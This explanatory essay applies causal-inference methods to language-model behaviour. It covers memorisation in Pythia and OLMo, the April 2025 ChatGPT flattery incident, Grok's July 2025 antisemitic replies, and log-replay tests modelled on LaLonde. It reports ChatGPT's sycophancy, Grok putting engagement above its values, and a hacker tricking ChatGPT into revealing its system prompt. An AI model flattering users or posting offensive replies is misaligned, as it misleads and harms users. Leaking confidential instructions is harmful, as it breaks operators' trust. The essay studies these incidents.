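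If the held-out texts came from exactly the same distribution as the training texts, shuffling would justify even the simple comparison at one checkpoint. Difference-in-differences also works when the two sets differ by a constant amount, which can happen if developers remove duplicates only from the training set. It is usually less noisy too, because if a text's scores at the two checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, subtracting the earlier score multiplies the variance by $2(1-\rho)$, which is a tenth when $\rho = 0.95$.

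Random order also protects against trends that are parallel on one scale but not on another. Suppose the probability of the correct next word rises from 0.10 to 0.20 in one group and from 0.20 to 0.40 in another. Both probabilities double, so the trends are parallel in logarithms but not in the probabilities themselves. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that parallel trends hold on every such scale essentially only where treatment is as good as random or untreated outcomes have a stable distribution. Shuffling the training data meets the first condition.

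### What the Pythia models memorised

Lesci and colleagues applied the estimator to Pythia, a set of open models with published checkpoints and a published data order. They used models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters to score 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts. They left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints might not match the recorded order, and the design requires a reliable record of when the model saw each text.

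Memorisation immediately after training on a text was strongest early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Memorisation of the text then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest had no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, many groups of texts no longer showed a significant effect, and the groups used most recently showed the largest effects. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model.

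Pythia's developers had found no effect of order on memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they used different measures and statistics. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) supports the later result with a randomised experiment that planted texts at different stages of training. The final model had not memorised texts planted only in the first quarter of training, but it had memorised those planted only in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout.

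Position in the order is still a compound treatment, because later texts come at a lower learning rate and are followed by less training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* how these two influences can mask each other. They reran a 50-billion-token stage of training for the model OLMo 2 1B, inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The official run, which lacked the insertions, served as the control.

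Documents inserted early and late left about equally strong traces in the final model, but their initial effects and retention differed greatly across checkpoints. The earliest documents had an initial effect of 0.084 nats per token and kept 21% of it, while the latest had an initial effect of 0.022 and kept 82%, so both ended near 0.018. This balance depends on how the developers lowered the learning rate, so it need not occur in Pythia, where recent texts had the advantage.

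Interference is large in this setting. In the OLMo experiment, arXiv papers that the model never trained on gained 0.042 nats per token relative to the control run, probably because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Training on a paper itself added only 0.023 nats per token. Anyone who compared arXiv papers from the training set with held-out forum posts would therefore mainly measure the effect of training on similar documents. In Pythia this effect should largely cancel, because the training and held-out samples come from nearly the same mixture of sources.

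The remaining effect is that of training on one text, given the other texts in that particular order. Their order can matter a great deal. In a fine-tuning experiment in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), moving one set of planted texts from after a second set to before it increased memorisation of 86% of the texts in the second set. The Pythia estimates are averages under a single shuffle, and another shuffle could change which texts the model memorises.

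### Possible cutoffs for prompts

To use regression discontinuity for a prompt feature, researchers would need a service that switches the feature on when some measured quantity passes a preset value. A limit on conversation length is poorly suited to this. If a service keeps only the latest 8,000 tokens, a conversation of 8,001 tokens loses a single token, so there is no jump to measure. If the service instead removes the oldest 2,000 tokens at once, there is a jump, but the missing text may contain an instruction, the user's opinion and an earlier refusal. The estimate would combine the effects of losing all of them.

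A service might also send prompts of more than 2,000 tokens to a larger model. If flattery jumped at that length, the likely cause would be the change of model rather than the length of the prompt, because prompts of 1,990 and 2,010 tokens are almost equally long. A cutoff identifies the effect of whatever the service changes there, not the effect of the quantity the service measures.

Classifier thresholds are more promising. A service might use a classifier to score each message for signs of distress from 0 to 1 and, when the score exceeds 0.7, add a note to the prompt asking the model to be gentle. If 40% of replies contain praise just below the threshold and 49% just above it, the note's estimated effect on praise is 9 percentage points for messages that score close to 0.7. This comparison does not estimate the effect of distress itself.

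Nothing else may change at the cutoff. The cutoff must also be independent of the outcomes, so the estimate would be suspect if the developers had picked 0.7 because they saw the model's behaviour change there. Users could interfere with the design by rewording messages to avoid the note, and a pile-up of scores just below the cutoff would suggest this. Once the note is in a conversation's context, it can influence replies to later messages that score below 0.7, so researchers should use only the first message of each conversation.

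Even with a clean threshold, anyone who has the model and the note can improve on regression discontinuity by rerunning messages with and without the note. Rerunning works at every score, requires no continuity assumption and takes little compute. It is also an alternative to difference-in-differences when a company changes a system prompt in deployment. Both designs are most useful where repeating the treatment would mean retraining the model.

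Even then, a randomised experiment may be practical. Banaei and colleagues tested thousands of documents with one additional run of a training stage. Lesci and colleagues trained their own models for the tokeniser study, so they could have chosen at random which subwords near the cutoff to include, without any extra training. BPE would have restricted the choice somewhat, because it builds some subwords out of others. The memorisation study used the existing Pythia models, whose shuffled data order already provided the randomisation.

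## Live changes to the system prompts of ChatGPT and Grok

A company that rewrites the system prompt of a running chatbot changes a prompt feature in a huge number of conversations at once. Outsiders can't rerun the earlier version of the service, so they have to treat the change as a natural experiment. Two incidents in 2025 look suitable. ChatGPT became excessively flattering in April, and xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July.

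### ChatGPT in April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A hacker tricked ChatGPT into revealing its system prompt before and after Sunday's change. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the two versions side by side. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee also wrote that the system message used at launch had unintended effects, and Fortune (2025) reported the comparison as a way of finding the cause.

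Willison later added a correction, because OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" line had not caused the increase in flattery. A copy of the prompt from 27 March already contained the line, so adding it cannot explain an increase a month later. The line may still have made the updated model more flattering than it would have been without it. In an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the increase to training, where it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

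The recovery is as hard to attribute as the onset. The rates of flattering replies below are invented.

| Period | Model | System prompt | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier | Old | 20% |
| 26–27 April | Updated | Old | 44% |
| Night of 27–28 April | Updated | New | 34% |
| 30 April | Earlier | New | 18% |

Flattery fell by 26 percentage points between Saturday 26 April and Wednesday 30 April, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall came from the prompt and how much from the model, because both changed. OpenAI changed the prompt first, which removed 10 points, and then restored the earlier model, which removed 16. If OpenAI had restored the earlier model first, the rollback would have removed 24 points and the new prompt only 2, because the earlier model had less flattery to remove.

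Hourly data could in principle isolate the effect of the prompt change on the night of 27–28 April. But only hours passed before the rollback began, and after that outsiders could not tell which model had answered a given user. The last row is also uncertain, because Willison describes the new prompt as a temporary workaround. OpenAI could have filled in all four rows by running the same messages through each combination of model and prompt.

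### Grok in July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the code that prepares posts on the social network X for Grok. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt but left the language model unchanged. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

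To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt and rerunning the model. It blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement above its core values and reinforce leanings users had already shown in a thread.

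Removing a line and rerunning the model on the same posts is a direct intervention, so a change of model or users cannot explain the difference. However, xAI published no rates or numbers of runs, and its list of the lines responsible does not show how they worked together. Suppose 6% of replies are offensive when lines A and B are both present and 1% otherwise. Removing either line lowers the rate by 5 points, and so does removing both. Adding just one of them to a prompt with neither would have no effect. For three lines, an experimenter would need to test all eight combinations, and should also delete a harmless instruction as a baseline.

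After deleting the instructions, xAI also simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies. Getting no offensive replies in this test would be only weak evidence that the deletion worked, because a post that gets an offensive reply one time in ten will usually get an inoffensive one on a rerun even if nothing has changed. The same posts also need to be rerun with the old prompt for comparison.

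Public posts pointed to a different instruction, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", which xAI had added to its published system prompt over the preceding weekend. PolitiFact partly attributed the incident to this change. But Willison noticed that the line xAI blamed, about offending people, does not appear in the history of its published prompts. Outsiders could therefore see only one of the two candidate causes.

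The published line was in place by 6 July and the hidden ones only from late on 7 July. If offensive replies increased only after 11 p.m. that night, the published line alone cannot explain the increase, although it may have made the hidden lines more harmful. Testing this requires posts saved at the time. Burke (2025) reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* that xAI was soon removing "inappropriate" posts, so a later collection would have missed many of the offensive replies.

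### An event study from outside

An event study estimates the effect of a change separately for each hour or day around it. For Grok, a good comparison group would be the same model reached through xAI's API, the interface that lets other programs use it, because xAI said the fault affected no other service. A researcher would send a fixed set of posts to both every hour, starting well before the change, and fit

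$$Y_{gt} = \alpha_g + \lambda_t + \sum_{k \neq -1}\delta_k\, D_g\,\mathbb{1}\{t - t_0 = k\} + \varepsilon_{gt}.$$

$Y_{gt}$ is the rate of offensive replies from service $g$ in hour $t$, and $t_0$ is the hour of the change. $\alpha_g$ captures constant differences between the services, and $\lambda_t$ captures anything that affects both in the same hour. $D_g$ is 1 for Grok on X and 0 for the API. $\delta_k$ measures how much the gap between the services $k$ hours after the change differs from the gap in the last hour before it. Averaging $\delta_k$ over the hours after the change gives a difference-in-differences estimate.

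Values of $\delta_k$ near zero before the update would support the assumption of parallel trends on X and in the API, but would not prove it. For ChatGPT, the comparison group could be a dated version of GPT-4o in the API, but the estimate for Wednesday would still combine the effects of the prompt and the rollback.

If the researcher uses real conversations instead of fixed posts, users may change their questions, because people try to reproduce an incident once it is in the news. *Asking Grok* (2026) draws on 169,137 public pairs of prompts and Grok replies, but most users in it prompted Grok only once, so a researcher could not follow the same people through the change. The New York Times avoided this problem by putting the same questions to successive versions of Grok, and The Decoder reports that by 11 July, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions.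 However, fixed questions do not separate the effect of a new prompt from that of a new model, and Musk introduced Grok 4 on 9 July.

Publicity also affects which replies outsiders see. The median Grok reply in *Asking Grok* received 44 views and no likes, so the screenshots that circulate are unusual. Replies after an incident can also be partly a result of its publicity. Willison (2025) quotes an xAI statement that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

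Users' reports are a weaker substitute for replies. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum and found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. They allowed the trend to change slope only at twelve model releases, so a change that began between releases would have been assigned to one of those dates. They also note that posts show what users find worth posting about. The forum has a median of 107 posts a day, which is too few to date a change to the hour. If 2% of posts mentioned flattery, there would be about two a day.

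Memory is also unreliable. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites a Reddit user who recalled April's GPT-4o as objective and blamed the versions after May, which conflicts with OpenAI's dates.

Even a sharp jump that coincides with a change may be due to chance. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) examined 47 weeks of visits from ChatGPT to web pages that their owner had reworked to attract such visits. A regression estimated an 82% jump at the date of the change (p = 0.001). When the study looked for jumps at earlier dates, when nothing had happened, it found some nearly as large, and the p-value rose to 0.16. An analysis of ChatGPT's two days of flattery in April 2025 would also need to check for similar jumps at earlier dates.

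### A silent change to Grok

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) happens to contain the data for a difference-in-differences estimate. The researchers asked chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity and migration. Between two rounds of tests in late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's average rating on the website rose from 33.2 to 71.0, while its average in the API stayed at 24.8. The estimate is 37.8 − 0 = 37.8 points.

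A change on the website is the likely explanation, but nobody documented what it was. Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the website could also have switched to another model or changed its search tools, and the estimate includes the effects of any such changes. The API is not guaranteed to be stable either. Gemini 2.0 Flash's API average fell from 63.3 in the first round to 40.0 a few weeks later.

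Three months later, the website's average for Grok 4.1 Fast had fallen from 71.7 to 5.5, while the API's average had stayed at about 75. Thirteen of the 15 website answers consisted only of a zero, which Scarso and colleagues interpret as a breakdown rather than a low rating. A difference-in-differences estimate of −66 points would hide this, so researchers should read the replies before averaging them.

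### Staggered rollouts

Companies often release a change to some users before others. If half of the users have it, a comparison that treats everyone as exposed will measure only half the effect. Testing before a launch also makes the date of a change less clear. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied an AI feature that went through about six months of A/B tests before its full launch. The researchers used the start of testing as the date of the change, partly because they did not know how the test version differed from the final one.

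A staggered rollout can also reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose a new system prompt reaches a company's phone app on Monday and its website on Tuesday. On each service, the prompt raises refusals by 4 points on the first day and by 10 from the second day, as conversations that began under the old prompt end. From Monday to Tuesday, refusals rise by 4 points on the website and by 6 in the app. Using the app as the comparison group gives an estimated effect of 4 − 6 = −2 points, although the prompt raised refusals on both services. The usual regression, with a constant for each service and each day, includes such comparisons in its average. To avoid them, researchers can compare each service only with services that have not yet received the change.

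### Instrumental variables

If a company decides at random who gets a change first, that decision can serve as an instrument for a prompt feature that the change encourages. Suppose an A/B test shows half of an app's users a box inviting them to add their own view. The box raises the share of prompts that state an opinion from 30% to 50%, and the share of replies that agree with the user from 41% to 44%. Let $Z$ be 1 for users who see the box, $D$ be 1 for prompts with an opinion, and $Y$ be 1 for replies that agree. The estimated effect of stating an opinion is

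$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z{=}0]}{\mathbb{E}[D \mid Z{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[D \mid Z{=}0]} = \frac{0.03}{0.20} = 0.15,$$

or 15 percentage points. The division works because the box changes only some users' behaviour. If it discourages nobody from stating an opinion, an assumption called monotonicity, then 20% of users are compliers, who state one only when they see the box. The other 80% would write the same prompt either way, so the whole 3-point increase must come from the compliers.

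Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but it does not guarantee exclusion, the assumption that the box affects agreement only through stated opinions. The box may also lead people to write longer messages, for example. If longer messages alone raised agreement by 1 point, the true effect of an opinion would be 2/20, or 10 points, and the estimate would be 5 points too high.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) shows how easily the exclusion restriction can fail. In the experiment, some participants were given a chatbot with a more sycophantic system prompt. The prompt made the chatbot's arguments more one-sided, but it also made the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 decision tasks. Random assignment identifies the effect of the whole prompt on people's decisions. Using that assignment as an instrument for one-sided arguments alone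 would also attribute the effects of flattery to those arguments.

### Fallbacks between models

Rate limits are another possible instrument. Some services use a premium model for certain requests and switch to a cheaper one when the premium model reaches its limit. A tutorial from freeCodeCamp simulates this with 50,000 requests. The premium model's share of requests drops from about 32% to zero during a fallback. In the simulation, the premium model raises task completion by 6 points, but ordinary regression estimates the gain at only 3.3 because the service sends harder requests to that model. Using fallbacks as the instrument gives an estimate of 6.0, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 9.7.

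The tutorial's fallbacks are random, but real ones may depend on the request. For example, Apache APISIX, a program that manages traffic to language model services, can set limits in tokens, so long prompts use them up sooner. Response speed also threatens the exclusion restriction. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) shows that providers can have an incentive to slow their models down to save money. If they do so when traffic is heavy, users may give up regardless of which model answers.

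No test can prove that the exclusion restriction holds, but a test can reveal a violation. Some requests would go to the cheaper model anyway, so a fallback does not change which model answers them. If completion also falls for these requests when the limit applies, fallbacks either affect completion in some other way or coincide with harder requests. Even a valid fallback instrument estimates the combined effect of switching models and any accompanying differences in the system prompt, so it cannot isolate the effect of one prompt feature.

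### Weak instruments

A weak instrument barely changes the feature, so the estimate is noisy and sensitive to small violations of exclusion. With 10,000 users in each group of the A/B test, the standard error of the 3-point rise in agreement is about 0.7 points. Dividing by 0.20, the rise in the share of opinions caused by the box, gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for the effect of an opinion. If the box raised that share by only 2 points, the standard error would be about 35 points, and the 1-point violation of exclusion would bias the estimate by 50 points instead of 5.

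Weak instruments also bias the estimate towards that of an ordinary regression. When the box has little effect on stated opinions, much of the measured difference in them between the two groups is due to chance, and that part is subject to the usual confounders. Researchers check an instrument's strength with the F-statistic. For one instrument, this is its effect on the feature divided by the standard error of that effect, squared. A rise from 30% to 32% gives about 9.4, just below the conventional minimum of 10, which later work suggests may be too low.

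### Deaton, Imbens and local effects

The 15-point estimate applies only to compliers, and economists call it the local average treatment effect (LATE). Suppose half the app's users are new and half are experienced, and the box raises the share who state an opinion by 30 points among new users and 10 points among experienced ones. Three quarters of the compliers are then new users. If stating an opinion raises agreement by 18 points for new users and 6 points for experienced ones, the estimate is 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 6 = 15 points, while the average effect over all users is 12 points.

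Angus Deaton criticised the reliance on such effects in 2010. He argued that the instrument, not the researcher's question, determines which group the estimate describes, and that an average for that group may reveal little about why a treatment works or whether it would work elsewhere. In his reply, *Better LATE Than Nothing*, Guido Imbens accepted that compliers are rarely the group a researcher would choose, but argued that a credible estimate for some people is worth more than a doubtful one for everyone, and that researchers can report it separately from any extrapolation.

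Which of them is right about a given study depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. With fallbacks, the compliers are requests that would have gone to the premium model if it had not reached its limit. A company deciding whether to raise the limit needs the effect on those requests, but a company deciding whether to use the premium model for everything does not. The freeCodeCamp tutorial mistakenly counts every request that meets a fallback as a complier, and finds that compliers resemble the rest. Most of those requests were going to the cheaper model anyway, and the true compliers are harder on average. For prompt features, Deaton's objection is much weaker when researchers can rerun the model, because they can edit the prompts of any group they like.

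This may be why instrumental-variable studies of prompt features are rare. None appears to exist for prompts written by ordinary users. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) uses ChatGPT outages as an instrument for whether students relied on ChatGPT at all, not for features of their prompts. The closest match is an experiment between models in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026). Smith, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned instructions to one model and used them as an instrument for whether its messages were attempts to persuade another. They acknowledge that the exclusion restriction only partly holds.

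### What deployment logs can show

Some logs contain natural randomness, because a model may by chance refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer a nearly identical one on another. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses this variation to compare what users did next in two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, covering 15 models. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and collection with precise enough data, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

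The method can examine models that companies have since retired, and it doesn't require anyone to answer risky prompts on purpose. But nearly identical prompts may differ in a phrase meant to get around the model's rules, and people who use such phrases may also be more persistent. Only exact duplicates sent to the same model version with the same settings rule this out. WildChat recorded the setting that controls randomness, while LMSYS let users adjust it and did not record their choices. Prompts that a model always refuses provide no comparison, so the evidence comes from borderline requests. Kireyev still prefers an A/B test, where possible, for estimating the effect on all users.

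A model's first reply becomes part of the input for its second, so researchers could in principle use the same randomness to estimate how an earlier refusal affects the model's later answers. But those answers exist only if the user continues. If refusals drive away less persistent users, those who continue after a refusal will be more determined on average than those who continue after other replies, and their follow-up prompts may differ for that reason alone.

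## LaLonde's job-training comparison as a test for prompt studies

Economists test how often the assumptions behind quasi-experiments fail by trying to answer, without randomisation, a question that a randomised experiment has already answered. The best-known example is LaLonde's (1986) *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*. Researchers who study prompts can easily make the same kind of comparison, because they can create the experiment themselves by editing logged prompts and rerunning the model.

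### Replacing the control group

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work programme offered 9 to 18 months of paid work to Americans with very poor job prospects, such as former drug addicts and women on welfare. Its administrators randomly assigned qualified applicants to the programme or to a control group. Among the men in LaLonde's data, the 297 trainees earned an average of $5,976 in 1978 and the 425 controls earned $5,090, so the training raised earnings by an estimated $886 for men. The estimate for women was $851.

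LaLonde then replaced the controls with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). The table gives some of the resulting estimates for men, in 1982 dollars.

| Method | Experimental controls | PSID | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | 886 | −15,578 | −8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | 798 | −8,067 | −4,416 |
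| Difference-in-differences | 847 | 425 | 1,714 |
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for age | 856 | −749 | 195 |
| Adjusted for all recorded variables | 662 | −1,228 | −805 |

The choice of method barely changed the estimate when the trainees were compared with the real controls. When they were compared with the survey groups instead, most methods implied that the training had reduced earnings, because the groups were so different to begin with. In 1975 the trainees had earned about $3,000 on average, the CPS men about $14,000 and the PSID men about $19,000.

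The experimental estimate of $886 has a standard error of $476, which gives a 95% interval from −$47 to $1,819, so a method that misses the estimate by a few hundred dollars has not clearly failed. Both simple difference-in-differences estimates fall inside this interval, but LaLonde doubted that an economist without the experiment would have reported them. The trainees were younger than the survey men, and their earnings had dipped just before the programme, so their earnings would probably have grown faster than the survey men's even without training.

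Checking whether a method finds an "effect" on earnings from before the training began is common but can mislead. One comparison group was 118 women from the PSID who had received welfare and were not working. Their earnings before the programme were within about $100 of the trainees', yet using them as the comparison group gave an estimate of around $3,000, more than three times the experimental one.

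### The dispute over matching

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, argued that the comparison could succeed if it used only survey respondents who resembled the trainees. They estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his recorded characteristics was a trainee. They discarded respondents whose scores were below the lowest trainee's, which removed 12,611 of the 15,992 men in the CPS group. They also kept only the 185 trainees whose 1974 earnings they could establish. For these men, the experimental estimate was $1,794. Matching each trainee to the respondent with the closest score gave $1,691 with the PSID and $1,582 with the CPS.

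Overlap was still limited. More than half the trainees had a propensity score above 0.8, but only seven of the PSID men did. The estimates also depended on the extra year of earnings. When Dehejia and Wahba left it out, grouping PSID men by propensity score gave estimates from −$1,023 to $482.

Smith and Todd (2003), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that the matching estimates depended heavily on the choice of variables and sample. Combining matching with difference-in-differences did best. They attribute this to the fact that it removes constant differences between the groups, such as differences in where people lived and how the data recorded their earnings.

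Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that each sample needs its own propensity score formula, chosen to balance the characteristics of the two groups. The table shows the matching estimates, in dollars, with each sample's own formula and with formulas borrowed from the other samples. The ranges cover both surveys.

| Sample | Experiment | Own formula | Borrowed formulas |
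|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde | 886 | 863 to 880 | −1,419 to 247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba | 1,794 | 1,589 to 1,869 | 1,283 to 1,991 |
| Smith and Todd | 2,717 | 2,705 to 2,711 | −77 to 1,494 |

Dehejia concluded that a careful researcher would trust only the middle row, because in the other two a small change to the formula changes the answer. This sensitivity is a useful warning sign that researchers can check for without an experiment. The matches in the other two rows are less persuasive than they look, because four estimates with standard errors between $817 and $1,474 all came within $23 of the experimental result. Sampling error would normally produce larger gaps, even with an unbiased method.

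Stable estimates are not enough to establish a causal effect either, as Imbens and Xu (2024) showed in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, using Dehejia and Wahba's sample. After they trimmed the CPS data to improve overlap, modern methods largely agreed with one another and with the experiment. They then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none can exist. They used 1975 earnings, which preceded the training, as the outcome, and removed 1975 earnings and employment from the adjustment. The estimated effect was near zero in the experimental data, but every method estimated a large negative effect with the CPS data, even after trimming.

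The main estimates could still be right despite this failure, because the missing confounder may have been 1975 earnings themselves, which the main analysis includes. But it may instead have been an unrecorded difference, such as perseverance, and without the experiment nobody could tell which. Imbens and Xu also found that most estimates for LaLonde's original sample of men were negative, even with modern methods and good overlap. They suspect that the success with the CPS data gave researchers false confidence.

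### Specification searches

Three years before LaLonde's paper, Leamer (1983) complained in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* that economists fit "many, perhaps thousands, of statistical models" and report the ones they like. The usual standard errors then mean little, because they are calculated as if the researcher had chosen the model in advance.

Leamer also described a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost, and credits the droppings. A second farmer credits the shade. The data fit both explanations. If shade has an effect $\gamma$ on the yield, and each unit of droppings comes with $r$ extra units of shade, then a regression that omits shade is off by $\gamma r$. The researcher knows neither number, so the honest uncertainty about the estimate has two parts:

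$$\text{total variance} = S + M.$$

$S$ is the sampling variance, and $M$ is the variance of the possible bias. Adding data reduces only $S$, which is negligible in a log of a million prompts.

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 2010, in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, that much of the field's credibility had since been restored by better research designs, by which they meant experiments and natural experiments in which researchers understand what determined who received the treatment. Imbens and Xu's results support this emphasis on design. Forty years of better estimators did not settle whether the survey men were comparable to the trainees. In data on lottery players, however, where the size of the prize depended heavily on luck, placebo tests supported the comparison. The researchers also had the players' earnings for the six years before they won,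 which gave them more to adjust for and to test.

### Replaying logged prompts

For a researcher who has a log and can still run the model that produced it, the comparison has five steps:

1. Estimate the feature's effect from the log, and fix the method before seeing any edited prompts.
2. Draw a random sample of the logged prompts. Remove the feature from those that have it and add it to those that lack it.
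3. Run the same model version, with the same settings, on the original and edited prompts.
4. Compare the estimate from the edits with the estimate from the log.
5. Repeat the procedure with a feature that should do nothing.

Rerunning the original prompts, instead of reusing the logged replies, also checks whether the researcher's setup matches the one that produced the log. If the model refused 26% of the prompts in the log but refuses 15% of them now, the researcher is probably missing part of the input, such as a system prompt, or running a different version of the model.

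Take the refusal example from the first section, with 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 real-use prompts. Suppose every test prompt contains a one-line notice that someone will score the answer, no real-use prompt does, and the notice doesn't affect the model's answers. Half of the test prompts and a tenth of the real-use prompts involve a harmful topic, which adds 20 percentage points to the chance of refusal in both formats.

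| Format | Refusals with the scoring line | Refusals without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 40% | 32% | 8 points |
| Free-form | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| All | 38% | 14% | 24 points |

Adjusting for format removes 16 of the 24 points. The other 8 remain because the analyst has not recorded the topic. They equal Leamer's $\gamma r$, with $\gamma = 20$ points and $r = 0.5 - 0.1$. The analyst cannot detect this problem from the table, and might be reassured that the gap is the same in both formats.

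In the replay, deleting or adding the scoring line leaves the topic as it was, so the average change in refusals is zero apart from chance. If the researcher edits 1,000 of the prompts and runs each version once, the standard error of this change is about 1.8 points. The adjusted estimate from the log has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The standard error of the difference between the two estimates is therefore roughly

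$$\sqrt{3.2^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 3.7 \text{ points},$$

so a disagreement of 8 points is just large enough to detect. More runs per prompt would make the replay more precise, but only a larger log would reduce the 3.2.

The replay shows that the log analysis is biased, but not which variables it omitted. An analyst who then also adjusts for topic will get an estimate near zero, as in the replay. But adding variables until the two estimates agree is a specification search towards a known answer, so the revised method needs a new test on a different feature or log.

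Economists have run comparisons like LaLonde's on voter mobilisation and online advertising, according to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025). It is hard to find tests that compare an adjusted estimate from logged prompts with the effect of editing the same prompts. Jonnalagadda's draft comes close, because it reports both the difference in refusals between test and real-use prompts and the effect of adding a notice announcing a test. But a test label and a notice are different features, so the two results do not show how well any adjustment works.

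A related approach is to discard part of a randomised trial's data in a way that creates confounding, and then check whether a method recovers the trial's answer. *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (2020) recommends this approach and evaluates seven methods on 37 data sets. *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* (2023) proves that earlier procedures for discarding data can leave data from which no method could recover the answer, however large the sample, and offers a procedure that avoids this.

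The mathematics data from Chen and colleagues would suit such a test, because they ran every instruction on every question. A researcher could keep a result from a complex instruction for 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones, and a result from a simple instruction for the rest. Every question would stay in the sample, so the researcher could check whether double machine learning recovers the average effect over the full grid. Success would be weaker evidence than success on a real log, because the researcher would have created the only confounder.

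Analysing the log is useful even when a replay is possible, because comparing the two shows how much error to expect from a log when a replay is no longer possible. Leamer held that the data contain no information about $M$, but repeated replays do provide some. Suppose that, across 20 features, the differences between log estimates and replay results average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points after allowing for sampling error. An estimate of 12 points from a retired model's log, with a sampling error of 1 point, then has a total standard error of $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.1$. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 22 points instead of from 10 to 14. This assumes that confounding is about as bad in the retired model's log as in the logs used for the comparisons.

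### Placebo outcomes and features

Placebo tests need only the log. In the example, the analyst could look for a feature that has the same confounder as the scoring line but cannot plausibly cause refusals. Suppose the log also contains prompts from a moderation team whose software adds a ticket number, and half of these prompts raise a harmful topic. The model refuses them 8 percentage points more often than other real-use prompts of the same format. Since a ticket number should not make a model refuse, the gap suggests that the adjustment has missed something. The placebo feature must not simply accompany the feature under study. If the ticket number appeared only on prompts with the scoring line, the gap would also include any real effect of the line.

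Adding and deleting the ticket number in a replay tests whether the editing itself affects refusals. If refusals change by more than chance would explain, either the number matters after all or the editing has altered something else. Paraphrase baselines provide a similar check for edits that reword the text.

A placebo outcome must be something that happened before the feature appeared, as 1975 earnings came before the training. In a long conversation, the analyst can use the model's earlier replies. If the scoring line first appears in the third message, but the model had already refused the first message more often in those conversations than in others, the line cannot have caused that difference. As with the trainees, the analyst may be able to correct the comparison by adjusting for the earlier refusals.

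Placebo dates apply the same idea to changes over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined how often people comparing two models' answers voted that both were bad. It estimated the jump in this rate at each major change to the voting page and at 36 placebo dates with no major change nearby. At the 5% level, 18% of the jumps at real changes were significant, but so were 14% of those at placebo dates, where chance alone should produce about 5%. The usual standard errors were therefore probably too small, and the real changes barely stand out from the placebo dates. The placebo dates were a week apart, while most estimates used three weeks of votes on each side, so a single unusual week could have produced several of the significant placebo results.

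### When the two estimates answer different questions

The log and the replay can disagree without either being wrong, because they may describe different prompts. In the job-training data, the experimental estimate was $886 for LaLonde's men, $1,794 for the subset with known 1974 earnings, and $306 after Imbens and Xu trimmed that subset to overlap with the PSID. Anyone who compared a survey estimate for the trimmed men with the $1,794 would have mistaken the effect of changing the sample for an error in the method.

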